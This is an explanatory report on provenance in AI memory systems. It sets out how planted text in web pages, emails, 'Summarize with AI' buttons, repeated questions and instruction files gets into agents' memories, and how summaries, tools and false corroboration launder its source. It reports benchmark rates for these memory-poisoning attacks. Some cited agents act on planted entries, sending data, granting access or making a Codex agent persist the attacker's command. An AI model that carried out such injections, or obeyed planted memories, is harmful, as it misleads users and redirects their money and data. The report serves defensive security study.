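# Provenance and source accountability for content written into AI memory systems

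## What an AI memory is, and what can be known about its source

An AI memory is information that an AI system keeps after one conversation or task has ended and can retrieve in a later one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep notes on their users, such as where they live, how they like a report laid out and what they are working on. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools such as a browser or a payment service, keep notes on projects, customers and procedures. The provenance of a memory is the account of where its content came from and how it came to be written. Provenance matters because the system acts on its notes, sometimes weeks later, when nobody involved is still looking at the original conversation or document.

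### How a system keeps and uses a memory

A large language model, the program at the core of these systems, does not ordinarily learn from its conversations while in use. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed, and each reply depends on the text in front of the model at that moment (the context). Memory works around this limit by storing information outside the model and later putting some of it back into the context. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) formalizes this process, in which retrieving stored information changes the model's output but not its weights.

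Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory* describes one of the simpler arrangements. Each agent session starts with an empty context, and anything the agent built up disappears when the session ends. A developer can therefore attach a "memory store", a collection of text documents that appears as a folder in the agent's workspace. The agent reads and writes these files with its ordinary file tools. People can also edit them, or fill the store before any agent has run. A file might hold a single line, such as an instruction to use tabs instead of spaces. A memory entry is one stored item of this kind, which the system can retrieve in a later session.

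Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, distinguishes between memory entries that record particular events, general facts drawn from those events, and reusable procedures. If a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, each correction is an event, and a system might infer from all three that "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". A procedure can be code. For example, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each routine that has worked and runs it again later.

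The life of an entry is a cycle. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, count six phases, of which four make up the ordinary round:

- **Writing.** The system commits something to memory, either because the user asked or on its own initiative.
- **Storing.** It indexes entries, compresses and merges them, and drops some.
- **Retrieving.** It looks for entries that bear on the present request, by similarity of meaning, by keyword or by following links between entries, and places what it finds in the context.
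- **Acting.** The model answers, plans or calls a tool with those entries in view.

The remaining two phases are sharing, when an entry travels to other agents or users, and forgetting, which includes restoring an earlier state.

Du writes the same loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first, the agent's action *a* at step *t* depends on the new input *x*, what the retrieval function *R* retrieves from the memory *M* for that input, and the current goals *g*. In the second, an update function *U* produces the next state of the memory from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. In a well-designed system, *U* summarises entries, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries as well as adding them. Because each action affects the next state of the memory, which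 affects the next action, one bad write can contaminate the store for many steps.

Users see less of an AI system's memory than they might expect. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, typically a request to remember something. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's post *Dreaming*, a background process has also put together memories from many chats without being asked. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, distinguishes visible memory, which the user can open, from internal memory, which may stay hidden.

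A memory can also be shared by several people. Claude Tag, an assistant that works inside a team's chat channels, keeps its notes by channel. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, a decision it records in one public channel is available in every other public channel of the workspace, and anyone in a channel can change that channel's notes. Someone may therefore rely on an entry supplied by a person they have never dealt with.

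Some AI memory is not text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) names three forms: separate units that someone can open and edit, information absorbed into the model's weights, and information held in the model's internal state. Information in the weights has no separate entry to open. The best-known example of saved internal state is the key-value cache, the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading a passage, which a system can keep to avoid rereading it. The design in *KV-LTM* (2026) stores the original text beside the cache, so the cache is never the only copy. This is a sensible precaution, but the text doesn't reveal everything the cache contains. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that reusing a cached state can lead to a different decision than recomputing it from the same visible text, because the cache carries traces of the context in which the system built it.

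### Injected, synthetic and derived memories

An **injected memory** is an entry put into memory by, or on behalf of, someone other than the party it appears to come from. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker gets mem0, a widely used memory program, to process the sentence "Alice was promoted to admin." The program stores the sentence as a dated, authoritative fact, and an agent handling Alice's requests then grants access above her clearance. The entry would look like the system's own record to a developer inspecting the store.

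A **synthetic memory** is an entry or history invented to serve as a record of something that did not happen, regardless of who wrote it. For example, a developer might load "User approved automatic renewal on 3 March" into a new customer's memory store when no customer has approved anything. Preloading content is not a problem in itself. Anthropic's sample is a file of formatting standards, which isn't presented as a record of an event.

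A **derived memory** is an entry the AI system wrote itself from other material, such as a summary of a web page or the date-format preference above. These entries are routine but not all alike. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, argue that a store should keep raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories separate, because the system has handled the evidence differently in each case.

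The categories overlap. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note of the gist in its own words. Weeks later a user asks about backups, and the agent sends the list. The note is derived, because the agent wrote it, and also injected, because an outsider supplied the instruction. Louck calls this laundering, which means rewriting, echoing or repeating content from an untrusted source in a way that makes it look as if it came from a trusted one.

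Importing a profile from another assistant is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describe much the same procedure. The user copies a ready-made prompt into the old assistant, which lists what it has stored, and then pastes the reply into the new one. Claude then extracts the key information and saves it as individual entries. No one is deceived, and the user pastes the text themselves, but another company's model wrote it and may have taken an item from a document the user never read.

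The resulting entries are derived. Whether they are also injected depends on where they appear to come from. An entry labelled "imported from another assistant at the user's request" shows its true source, while the same entry filed as something the user told Claude does not. Anthropic's suggested prompt requests the date of each memory and, where possible, the user's own words, but not the source, so an attribution that the first assistant had kept could easily be lost at this step.

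### Five questions about one entry

The **origin** of an entry is the party and channel from which its content first reached the system. Its **lineage** is the recorded chain of earlier entries and inputs it was made from. **Provenance**, strictly, is origin and lineage together with the time and circumstances of writing. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a provenance record can contain sources, timestamps, lineage, transformations, a confidence level, and a trail of who or what altered the entry.

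It is tempting to treat a record like that as a general seal of quality. It bears on several questions, though, and they come apart:

1. Who wrote the entry? The answer names a **principal**: an identified user, agent, tool or outside service.
2. Has anyone changed it since? This is its **integrity**.
3. What was it made from? This is its lineage, leading back to its origin.
4. What may it justify? This is its **authority**, which can run from informing an answer to triggering a payment.
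5. Is it true?

The record format in *MemLineage* (2026), a proposed security system for agent memory, has fields for the writer, a signature that exposes alteration, fingerprints of the source material with a list of parent entries, and a trust level that a policy can act on. It has no field for whether the entry is true, and it is hard to see what such a field could contain. **Authentication** can likewise show that an entry is what someone claims it to be without showing that its content is true.

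Anthropic's platform records which user, service account, access key or session performed each operation on a memory. Knowing which session created a file does not tell an auditor whether someone later edited it. That requires the version history, which Anthropic also keeps, though it may delete older versions after 30 days.

A matching checksum (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does) shows that an entry's text is what the system saved, but not what that text was based on. Lin and colleagues define integrity more broadly than this report does. Their definition also covers whether a rewriting preserved the information and authority that a later decision relies on, so a summary that states a user's tentative remark as fact violates it. In the narrower sense used here, the same summary has integrity as long as its text hasn't changed since the system saved it.

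Changes to a memory can also be legitimate. OpenAI gives the example of ChatGPT revising "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. If ChatGPT used only the old entry and the calendar, nobody reported that the trip took place. A user could check the list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show every factor behind the response.

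Even a complete lineage does not settle what an entry may be used to justify. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The user lives in Seattle", which can come from the user or from a third party's report. It may be true either way, but only the user's own statement could authorise a change to the user's profile. In the paper's other example, a calendar tool can attest that a slot is free, but this does not authorise the conclusion that the user wants to book it. Authority here depends on the rules of whoever runs the system. *Manufactured Confidence* acknowledges that in Alice's case, granting access is a policy choice rather than a model failure if the deployment is meant to rely on stored clearances. An **action gate**, a check outside the model that allows or refuses an action based on the provenance of the memories behind it, can enforce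 such rules, but the operator must still set them.

Authority and truth can each exist without the other. A user who mistypes an account number has given a fully authorised but false instruction, while a stranger's accurate remark authorises nothing. A true entry can also become false over time. *TRACE* (2026), a study of when memories stop applying, gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation that remains fully traceable after the customer has cancelled the booking. A false memory can still cause an action "while supporting nothing", as Wang and colleagues put it.

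### The supplier's bank details

A small firm has an agent that helps with purchasing. The agent reads a supplier's web page, on which an outsider has posted new bank details, and saves a note: "Supplier is paid at account 4471". Three weeks later an employee asks it to pay the supplier's invoice of €18,400. The request is genuine and doesn't mention an account, so the agent takes the number from memory. (Zhan and colleagues build their test cases the same way, with a later request that leaves out the crucial value.)

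The agent wrote the note, so a log that named the agent would be correct, but it would omit the outsider the number came from. A fuller entry reading "from the supplier's website" would show where the agent found the number but not who put it there. That could have been the supplier, its web designer or a stranger with a stolen password.

The note has not changed since the agent saved it, so a signature check would pass. The tampering took place on the web page, before the note existed.

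The memory was made from one web page, as it stood on one day. If the agent kept a copy, the firm can check how the number appeared there and whether anything about it was odd. A link alone may be useless, because the supplier could have noticed the intrusion and cleaned up the page since.

It is up to the firm to decide *what the note may justify*, preferably in advance. Zhan and colleagues would class the note as "unendorsed", so the agent may keep it as context but may not take a protected action on it without the user's approval. The agent could tell the employee that the website showed a new account and suggest a check, but it could not send the €18,400 on the basis of the note alone. The employee did approve a payment to the supplier, but that approval hardly covers an account number the employee has never seen.

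The note is true only if account 4471 belongs to the supplier, and nothing stored with the note can establish that. Someone has to ask, for instance by calling the supplier on a number from an old contract. Suppose the supplier confirms that it changed banks and posted the details itself. The note would then be true, but it would still be an unaltered sentence that the agent wrote from a single web page, and the firm would still have had no good reason to move €18,400 based on it without checking.

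## How content enters memory without a known source

The purchasing agent saved the false account number although no one had told it to remember anything. It was reading a web page for another purpose and judged one line worth keeping. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of four "write channels" through which an agent stores content for later sessions. The channels differ in what prompts the write and who decides the wording, but an entry can lose its source in any of them.

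### The four write channels

The simplest way for content to enter memory is for the user to ask the assistant to remember something. But a language model receives everything in its context as one run of text, with no firm boundary between what the user typed and what a document contains, so a sentence on a web page phrased as a request to remember something can trigger the same write. A document can also make the write conditional on an everyday reply such as "yes". The next time the user agrees to something, the assistant saves the entry, and the user seems to have consented to it.

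Many agents also have a standing instruction in their system prompt (text from the operator that the model reads before any conversation) to save whatever seems relevant or important, and the model decides what qualifies. An attacker can therefore plant a memory without giving the agent a command. A document about the office network might mention, as if it were routine, that staff re-enter their passwords at a certain web address, and the agent may save this as company policy. A file can also contain a made-up record of a successful task, formatted like the agent's own notes on past work. If the agent saves this synthetic memory, written by an outsider, it may repeat the steps when a similar task comes up.

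In compaction, the agent automatically condenses a conversation and saves the summary when the conversation outgrows the context or the session ends. What the summary keeps depends on the model's estimate of what mattered, which tends to favor repeated claims, so an attacker can repeat a claim in different words to make it more likely to be kept. The attacker also has some influence over timing, since a long enough document will fill the context and trigger compaction while the planted claim is still there. The summary can then put the claim next to things the user actually said, which is one way laundering happens.

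Some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, or "skill". If one step of the task came from a planted file, the skill will contain that step too. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, keeps revising its skills as it uses them and treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so a bad step can become more entrenched each time it works.

Dash and colleagues trace all of this to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which does not reliably separate instructions from data and cannot reliably tell which part of its context a statement came from. Prompts add two more: vague rules about what to save, and compaction prompts that don't ask for trusted and untrusted material to be kept apart. The remaining five are in the surrounding software:

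- Nothing inspects an entry between the decision to save it and the save itself.
- Text from users, tools and old memories shares a single context.
- Outside text can set off compaction.
- Nothing checks a new skill.
- Self-revision reinforces a bad skill.

When a memory lacks information about its source, the system often had that information at an earlier stage. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security firm Forcepoint in which a travel assistant visits a web page containing hidden text. A browser tool downloads the whole page, and a separate program extracts both the visible and the hidden text and passes them to the model as plain text, so nothing distinguishes the hidden lines when the model selects what to remember. The assistant stores a fake booking provider as a trusted fact and later recommends it. Forcepoint also lists shared documents, support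 tickets, email footers and chat messages as possible carriers, and an office agent reads these every day.

### How often the attacks work

To measure the problem, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test attacks. Each one gives an agent an ordinary task, such as handling email or reading a file, with text planted in the material. After the session, a language model judge checks the agent's memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. The agent then gets a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether its behaviour reflects the planted entry. The tests cover six classes of attack on two agents, HERMES and the open-source personal agent OpenClaw.

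| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used, if written | OpenClaw: both | HERMES: written | HERMES: used, if written | HERMES: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command conditional on a user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
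| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Record of a task that never happened | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Planted step in a skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

OpenClaw does not create skills, so the last class does not apply to it. The "both" columns multiply the other two to give the share of all test attacks that changed the agent's later behaviour. That share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

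Those averages are well below the benchmark's headline numbers. Dash and colleagues report an average "attack success rate" of 50.46% across the two agents, but this counts successful writes to memory. The term usually means the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's intended action. Their second headline figure, 41.05%, covers only entries already in memory. Either number alone can mislead. On OpenClaw, for example, a conditional command was nearly four times as likely as an explicit one to produce an entry, but the agent used the entry far less often, so the two attacks were about equally effective.

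The gap between the agents comes largely from their design. HERMES saves more freely, compacts sooner, and loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. In these tests, OpenClaw retrieved memory only when the model called a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the behaviors that make memory useful over long tasks also make it easier to poison. The result is plausible, but both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and another model might have behaved differently.

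The benchmark also simplified delivery for email, Slack and web browsing by placing the planted text in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction to the agent to treat it as untrusted. The text would not arrive that way in practice, but the test does suggest that a source label in the prompt is a weak barrier if nothing outside the model enforces it.

### Why a conditional rate is not an end-to-end rate

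A planted memory has to survive several steps before it does any damage:

P(attack succeeds) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(used, given retrieved)

A study can report a high success rate for the last step even if the rate for the first is close to zero. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the steps separately, using instructions planted in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. Once an agent had retrieved a false memory relevant to its task, it did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model. Over the whole chain, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of cases for the same kind of task.

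Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for the low end. When it managed its own memory, it saved only 6.5% of the planted items meant to cause an action. The retrieval rate was 94%, and the model acted on a retrieved false memory 60% of the time. Multiplied together, these rates imply that a complete attack would succeed just under 4% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues had a sound reason for testing the steps separately, because so few successful writes would have left them almost nothing to study in the later steps. Lin and colleagues also warn against reading the study's conditional rates as rates for a complete attack.

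The later request also matters. When it was unrelated to the planted memory, the complete attack worked at most 5% of the time.

Pulipaka and colleagues also took some attacks that had already succeeded and tried them by hand on the public web versions of the assistants. Of these, 24 of 25 produced the intended memory on both ChatGPT and Claude. The trial confirms that attacks that succeed in the laboratory can also work on the real products, but it doesn't show how often a new attempt would succeed, especially on Claude.

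Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* reports that an attack called GhostWriter got its content into memory about 98% of the time and activated it about 60% of the time. Because nearly all writes succeed, the complete attack works in roughly three out of five attempts, whether the 60% is a share of all attempts or only of successful writes.

The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports that a single email planted a false memory, kept the change out of the agent's reply and swayed a later session in 87.5% of background runs on OpenClaw, far above the 5% in MPBench on the same agent. The MemGhost tests used a different underlying model (GPT-5.4), and the researchers had trained a program to write such emails. They also targeted the files OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, so the false memory could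 take effect without being retrieved by a search. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so the 87.5% does not account for emails a spam filter would have blocked.

### Planting a memory by asking questions

The attacks described so far use documents. When many people share one memory, an ordinary user can also plant content in it by asking questions. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this with an attack called MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*.

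The targets in one study included an agent that answers questions about patient records. The agent stores each question with its own reasoning and the code it ran, then retrieves similar cases as examples for later questions. The attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. They ask about A and add a false explanation for looking under B, which the agent follows in its reasoning. They gradually shorten the explanation in later questions, but the agent keeps switching to B, using its earlier answers as examples. Eventually, the stored case contains a normal question about A and the agent's own reasoning redirecting it to B. Someone inspecting the case would find no trace of the false explanation and nothing identifying who asked the question.

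Dong and colleagues tested three agents, for shopping, patient records and general questions. An average of 98.2% of the injections succeeded, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions produced the attacker's reasoning. They calculated the second figure after submitting all the attack questions, whether or not each had worked, so it is not limited to cases where the injection succeeded. Other test conditions favored the attack. The memory started empty or with four records, and the patient-record and general-question agents stored every case, so the attack did not have to influence what they saved.

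In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a clinical-record agent and varied what was already in memory (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). With an empty store, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six legitimate memories already in place, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to below 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

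The two models seem to have resisted the attack for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent mostly retrieved other memories instead of the planted cases. Llama accepted almost every planted instruction but still gave the right patient's data, apparently because the correct examples outweighed the false one. Nothing checked where a memory came from in either case. The protection also weakened as the agent retrieved more memories per question. With ten memories instead of three, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

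Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison this way. Their test was too limited to support that claim. They used one pair of patients, two small models and an attacker who asked only two to four questions, while Dong and colleagues allowed fifteen. They also matched memories by counting differences in spelling, a cruder method than the original study's matching by meaning.

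When Dong and colleagues raised the number of legitimate questions from 25 to 100, success at swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but success at swapping drugs or shopping items stayed above 80%. Their legitimate questions never mentioned the attacker's chosen patient, drug or product. Whether the memory already holds correct records about the same patient, drug or product may therefore matter more than how many records it holds overall. If so, the attack would be more likely to succeed against a newly admitted patient than against one with a long file.

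### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

The best-documented attempts outside the laboratory came from ordinary businesses. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers reported finding 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional content in an assistant's memory, among links to AI assistants observed in email traffic over 60 days. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in 14 industries such as finance, health, legal services and recipe sites.

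The companies put these prompts behind buttons marked "Summarize with AI" or similar sharing links. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in. The message asks for a summary of the page, then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. The most aggressive examples added full marketing copy, with product features and selling points. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, including a code package called CiteMET, whose promoters advertise the technique as a search-marketing trick for AI. A website owner only needs to install a plugin to use it.

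Microsoft counted attempts and gives no figure for how many people clicked or how many memory entries resulted. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. The 31 companies are therefore good evidence that businesses want to do this and find it easy to try, but weak evidence of how many memories now contain an advertisement.

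The source of text from the buttons is harder to label than that of text from a poisoned web page. When an agent reads a page through its browser tool, the system can at least record that the text came from outside. The button's text arrives in the user's input box, from the user's account, during the user's session. A system that labels text by channel will identify the channel correctly but record the user as the author, even though a marketing department wrote the text.

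The false attribution can then become part of the memory itself. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a screenshot from Microsoft's demonstration with a fictitious website. An entry in the assistant's saved memories, dated 29 January 2026 and listed under "Interests", records the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice, although the user had expressed no such preference. In the supplier example, a careful log would at least have led an investigator to the website, but here it would lead back to the user.

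A person who clicks on "Summarize" has agreed to a summary, and it is a stretch to treat that as a standing recommendation of the publisher, even though the user did send the message and could have read it first. Microsoft points out that hovering over the button reveals the full address, including the prompt. The assistant's provider can use the technical difference between text that comes in through a link and text that someone types, and a label such as "pre-filled by a link" would preserve this distinction. The distinction disappears if the website persuades the user to copy and paste the prompt instead, a method Microsoft also lists.

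MPBench would not catch any of this, because these companies put messages into the user's channel and Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot do that.

Microsoft notes that many of the sites had comment sections or forums. An assistant that has learned to treat a site as authoritative may also trust whatever strangers post there.

### Use by criminals

There is much less evidence of criminal use. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, wrote in November that researchers were now warning about the technique. Demonstrations on real products have also come from researchers. MemoryTrap, for example, compromised the memory of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code so that one poisoned item could spread between sessions and users. Cisco researchers found and disclosed it, and the vulnerability has been fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory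 attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026).

The closest thing to a real malicious case involves an instruction file, not a memory entry. Developers use such files to give standing instructions to coding agents. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a malicious one on a customer's computer. It was disguised as dull engineering guidelines and was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious software package, but Forever's software blocked the installation. In the firm's own tests, Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts, and it also changed its settings so that the attacker's command would run in every later session. An instruction file differs from a memory entry mainly in who normally writes it.

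The low number of known cases may also reflect a failure to detect others, though this is hardly evidence of many hidden attacks. If an agent read the wrong page and a payment went astray three weeks later, it would look like a clerical error or ordinary invoice fraud. Without a record of where the agent's information came from, the firm might never connect the payment to the page. The investigators at Forever had the planted file and still could not find out how it had got onto the customer's computer.

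## How a memory loses its source when it is rewritten

The purchasing agent still had the URL of the supplier's web page in its context when it wrote "Supplier is paid at account 4471", but it left the URL out of the note. Most memory programs do something similar, because they store short rewritten notes instead of the original text.

A model costs more and takes longer to run when it has to read more text, so a system can't put months of conversation back into the context for every request. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, points out that developers tune memory systems for length, speed and retrieval quality, all of which improve when the system drops words that don't carry the answer. Those words include hedges, dates and attributions. For example, "according to its website" takes up space but doesn't help an agent find the supplier's account number.

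Whatever the note leaves out is lost to any later step that has only the note to work from. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses this in terms of probability. Let *h* be the full history, *m* the note made from it and *s* the actual state of the world. For an agent that reads only the note, the best available estimate is

P(s | m) = Σₕ P(s | h) P(h | m)

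which is an average over all the histories that could have produced the same note. The supplier might have given the firm its new account number by phone, or a stranger might have put it on the website. Both histories can lead to the same six words, and no amount of careful thought about those words will tell the agent which one happened.

A source is more likely to survive rewriting in some forms than in others. Kwon took 60 claims, each with a qualification such as "unconfirmed rumour", and had models compress them along with filler notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification 14% of the time when it was in brackets and 30% of the time when it had its own labelled field. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 41% and 56%. Padding the bracketed remark didn't help. The word limits were very tight (12 or 25 words for eight notes), so a real system would probably lose fewer qualifications.

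### The agent's own summary

Louck identifies three forms of laundering: the agent summarizes untrusted text, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted items appear to agree with each other. The account number could be laundered in any of these ways.

Summaries can remove a memory's source gradually. Suppose an agent first notes "Supplier's website lists account 4471". At the end of the session, it shortens this to "Supplier is paid at account 4471". A month later, it merges the line into a description of the user's habits as "User pays this supplier at account 4471". Each edit looks routine, but the memory now records an account number from an outside website as the user's own practice.

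*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a memory losing its source in one step. A web page contains an instruction for the agent to resume "workflow PM-A011" when it next sets up a monitor. The memory program stores this as "user workflow memory: resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup". The instruction now appears to come from the user's past work.

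Lin and colleagues note that when a system distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, it may also give the lesson higher priority in retrieval and make it seem more authoritative.

### A trusted tool that repeats untrusted text

Now suppose the agent looks up the supplier's details in the firm's accounting program instead of opening the web page. The program fills in missing details from suppliers' websites. It returns 4471, and the agent saves "Account 4471, from the accounting program".

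That note is accurate, and no one has reworded anything. But the firm trusts its accounting program far more than the public web, and the note records only the last place the number came from. A digital signature on the program's reply wouldn't help, because it would prove only which program sent the number, not where the program got it. Xu and colleagues likewise distinguish a tool's authenticated "envelope" from the content inside. Their remedy, like Louck's, is to trust a tool's output no more than the material that went into it.

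### Several planted items that look like agreement

The outsider could also post account 4471 in several places, such as the supplier's website, a trade directory and a forum. The agent reads all three at different times and saves three notes. When the invoice arrives, the agent finds three entries with the same number and none with a different one. Even a firm that requires two matching sources before a payment would pay this invoice.

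The rule fails because it counts entries rather than independent sources. Louck's example of real corroboration is an internal registry together with a confirmation from the bank. Two copies of the same web page wouldn't qualify.

An agent can produce this false agreement by itself. Each time it uses a note, it may save a new one about what it did, such as "Checked supplier details, account 4471", and the next search finds both. Li, Yao and colleagues tested this effect in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), using 190 questions on four memory programs. They stored an outdated answer, retrieved it six times, and in one version of the test saved a derived note after each retrieval. Saving the derived notes sharply raised the old answer's share of the search results in all four programs, while retrieval alone left it essentially unchanged.

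Li and colleagues then added a verified correction. Copies of the old answer continued to crowd it out of the results, and their share barely fell over 30 further searches, even though the system saved nothing new. The researchers had forced the system to save a new note after every retrieval, so the test doesn't show how quickly copies build up in normal use. It does suggest that adding the right account number to the firm's memory might not be enough to displace the wrong one.

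### Malleable defences

Louck uses the term "malleable" for a defence that laundering can fool. Let *D* be a defence that gives each memory item *x* one of three labels, in rising order of trust:

untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted

Let 𝒜 be the three forms of laundering, and 𝒜* any sequence of them. The defence is malleable if there is some item *x* and some transformation τ in 𝒜* for which

D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x)

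A defence is malleable if an attacker can transform some item in a way that raises its apparent authority without any trusted party's consent; otherwise, it is non-malleable.

Suppose the firm labels each item by its author. The web page is labelled "untrusted", but the agent's summary of it is labelled "agent", so summarising has raised the label and the defence is malleable. A defence that looks for suspicious wording has the same weakness if the page contains such wording and the summary doesn't. If the employee checks the number and approves it, the label can legitimately rise, because the employee is a trusted party.

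A system can meet the definition of non-malleability by labeling everything "trusted", because no label can rise any further, or by labeling everything "untrusted" and never acting on its memory. The original label therefore has to be right as well, and Louck assumes that a monitor can assign it correctly from the channel through which the text arrived. But text from a "Summarize with AI" button could get the highest label immediately, without laundering.

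### How often it happens

Louck tested eight models with no defence in place. The attacker's action went ahead in 84% of runs when the planted text was stored directly. Laundering the text lowered that rate to 74% with the agent's own summary, 68% when a trusted tool repeated the text, and 61% with false agreement. Laundering did help the attacker against a defence that scored the content of memories. That defence stopped every direct attack but let laundered ones through 68% of the time, the same average as with no defence.

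These percentages may rest on only a few distinct scenarios. Each model had 24 runs per type of attack, and 19 of the 32 results are 67%, as we would expect if an attack reliably worked in two out of three scenarios.

Xu and colleagues studied separately what happens to the source and to the action. In each scenario, an agent read outside content containing a planted instruction, and a language model (the "memory writer") turned the content into a memory. In a later task, the agent retrieved the memory and could take a high-risk action, such as making a payment or sending an email. Some scenarios came from templates, and others were based on AgentDojo, a public test suite with banking, travel, Slack and office tools.

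The laundering rate is the share of attack scenarios in which the stored memory presents the outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a kind of confirmation. The attack success rate, by contrast, depends on what the agent later does. With no defence, the results were:

| Memory writer | Templates: laundered | Templates: attack succeeded | AgentDojo: laundered | AgentDojo: attack succeeded |
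|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7% | 26.7% | 95.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 49.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 5.2% |

Xu and colleagues highlight the 93.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama3-8B did even worse. With only 30 template scenarios, the difference is two cases.

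On the AgentDojo tasks, almost every memory misrepresented its source, yet for five of the six writers the attack succeeded at most one time in eight. When the agent kept the raw text instead of a summary, the attack succeeded every time. Summaries probably often lost some detail that the attack needed. With Mistral-7B, for example, summarising cut attack success from 100% to 5.2% but raised the laundering rate from zero to 96.9%. Each memory was tested on only one later task, so the low success rate doesn't show that these memories would be harmless in others.

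The laundering rates are probably close to a worst case, because all six writers were small open models that were told to write a helpful memory but not to keep track of sources. The results show how readily a source disappears when nobody asks for it, but models may still be able to preserve it.

### Notes that are too confident

A note can gain authority without any attacker. In a harmless version of Alice's case from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), the agent is told only that "someone said" she was promoted, and the memory system stores the promotion as a dated fact. A standard test of factual accuracy would pass this note because the claim itself is unchanged. This problem accounted for 55% of the bad notes made from conversational hearsay but only 7% of those made from business email.

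The rewriting step seems to cause the loss. In the *Manufactured Confidence* tests, the memory programs mem0 and LangMem both turned a hedged remark into a flat statement for all five phrasings tried, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Zep, which organises memories as a network of linked facts, did somewhat better. It never turned "probably an admin" into a fact, but it turned a rumour into a fact for 11 of 12 people and dropped the speaker's name or role for all 12.

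Losing the hedge may affect the agent more than losing the source. When the memory contained the false statement "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models tested wrongly approved 81% of access requests. Adding that a user had said so substantially reduced approvals for only one model, to 47%. Adding "probably" reduced approvals to between 0 and 40%, depending on the model, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five. These scenarios were artificial, but the result is consistent with MPBench, where a source label in the prompt also gave little protection.

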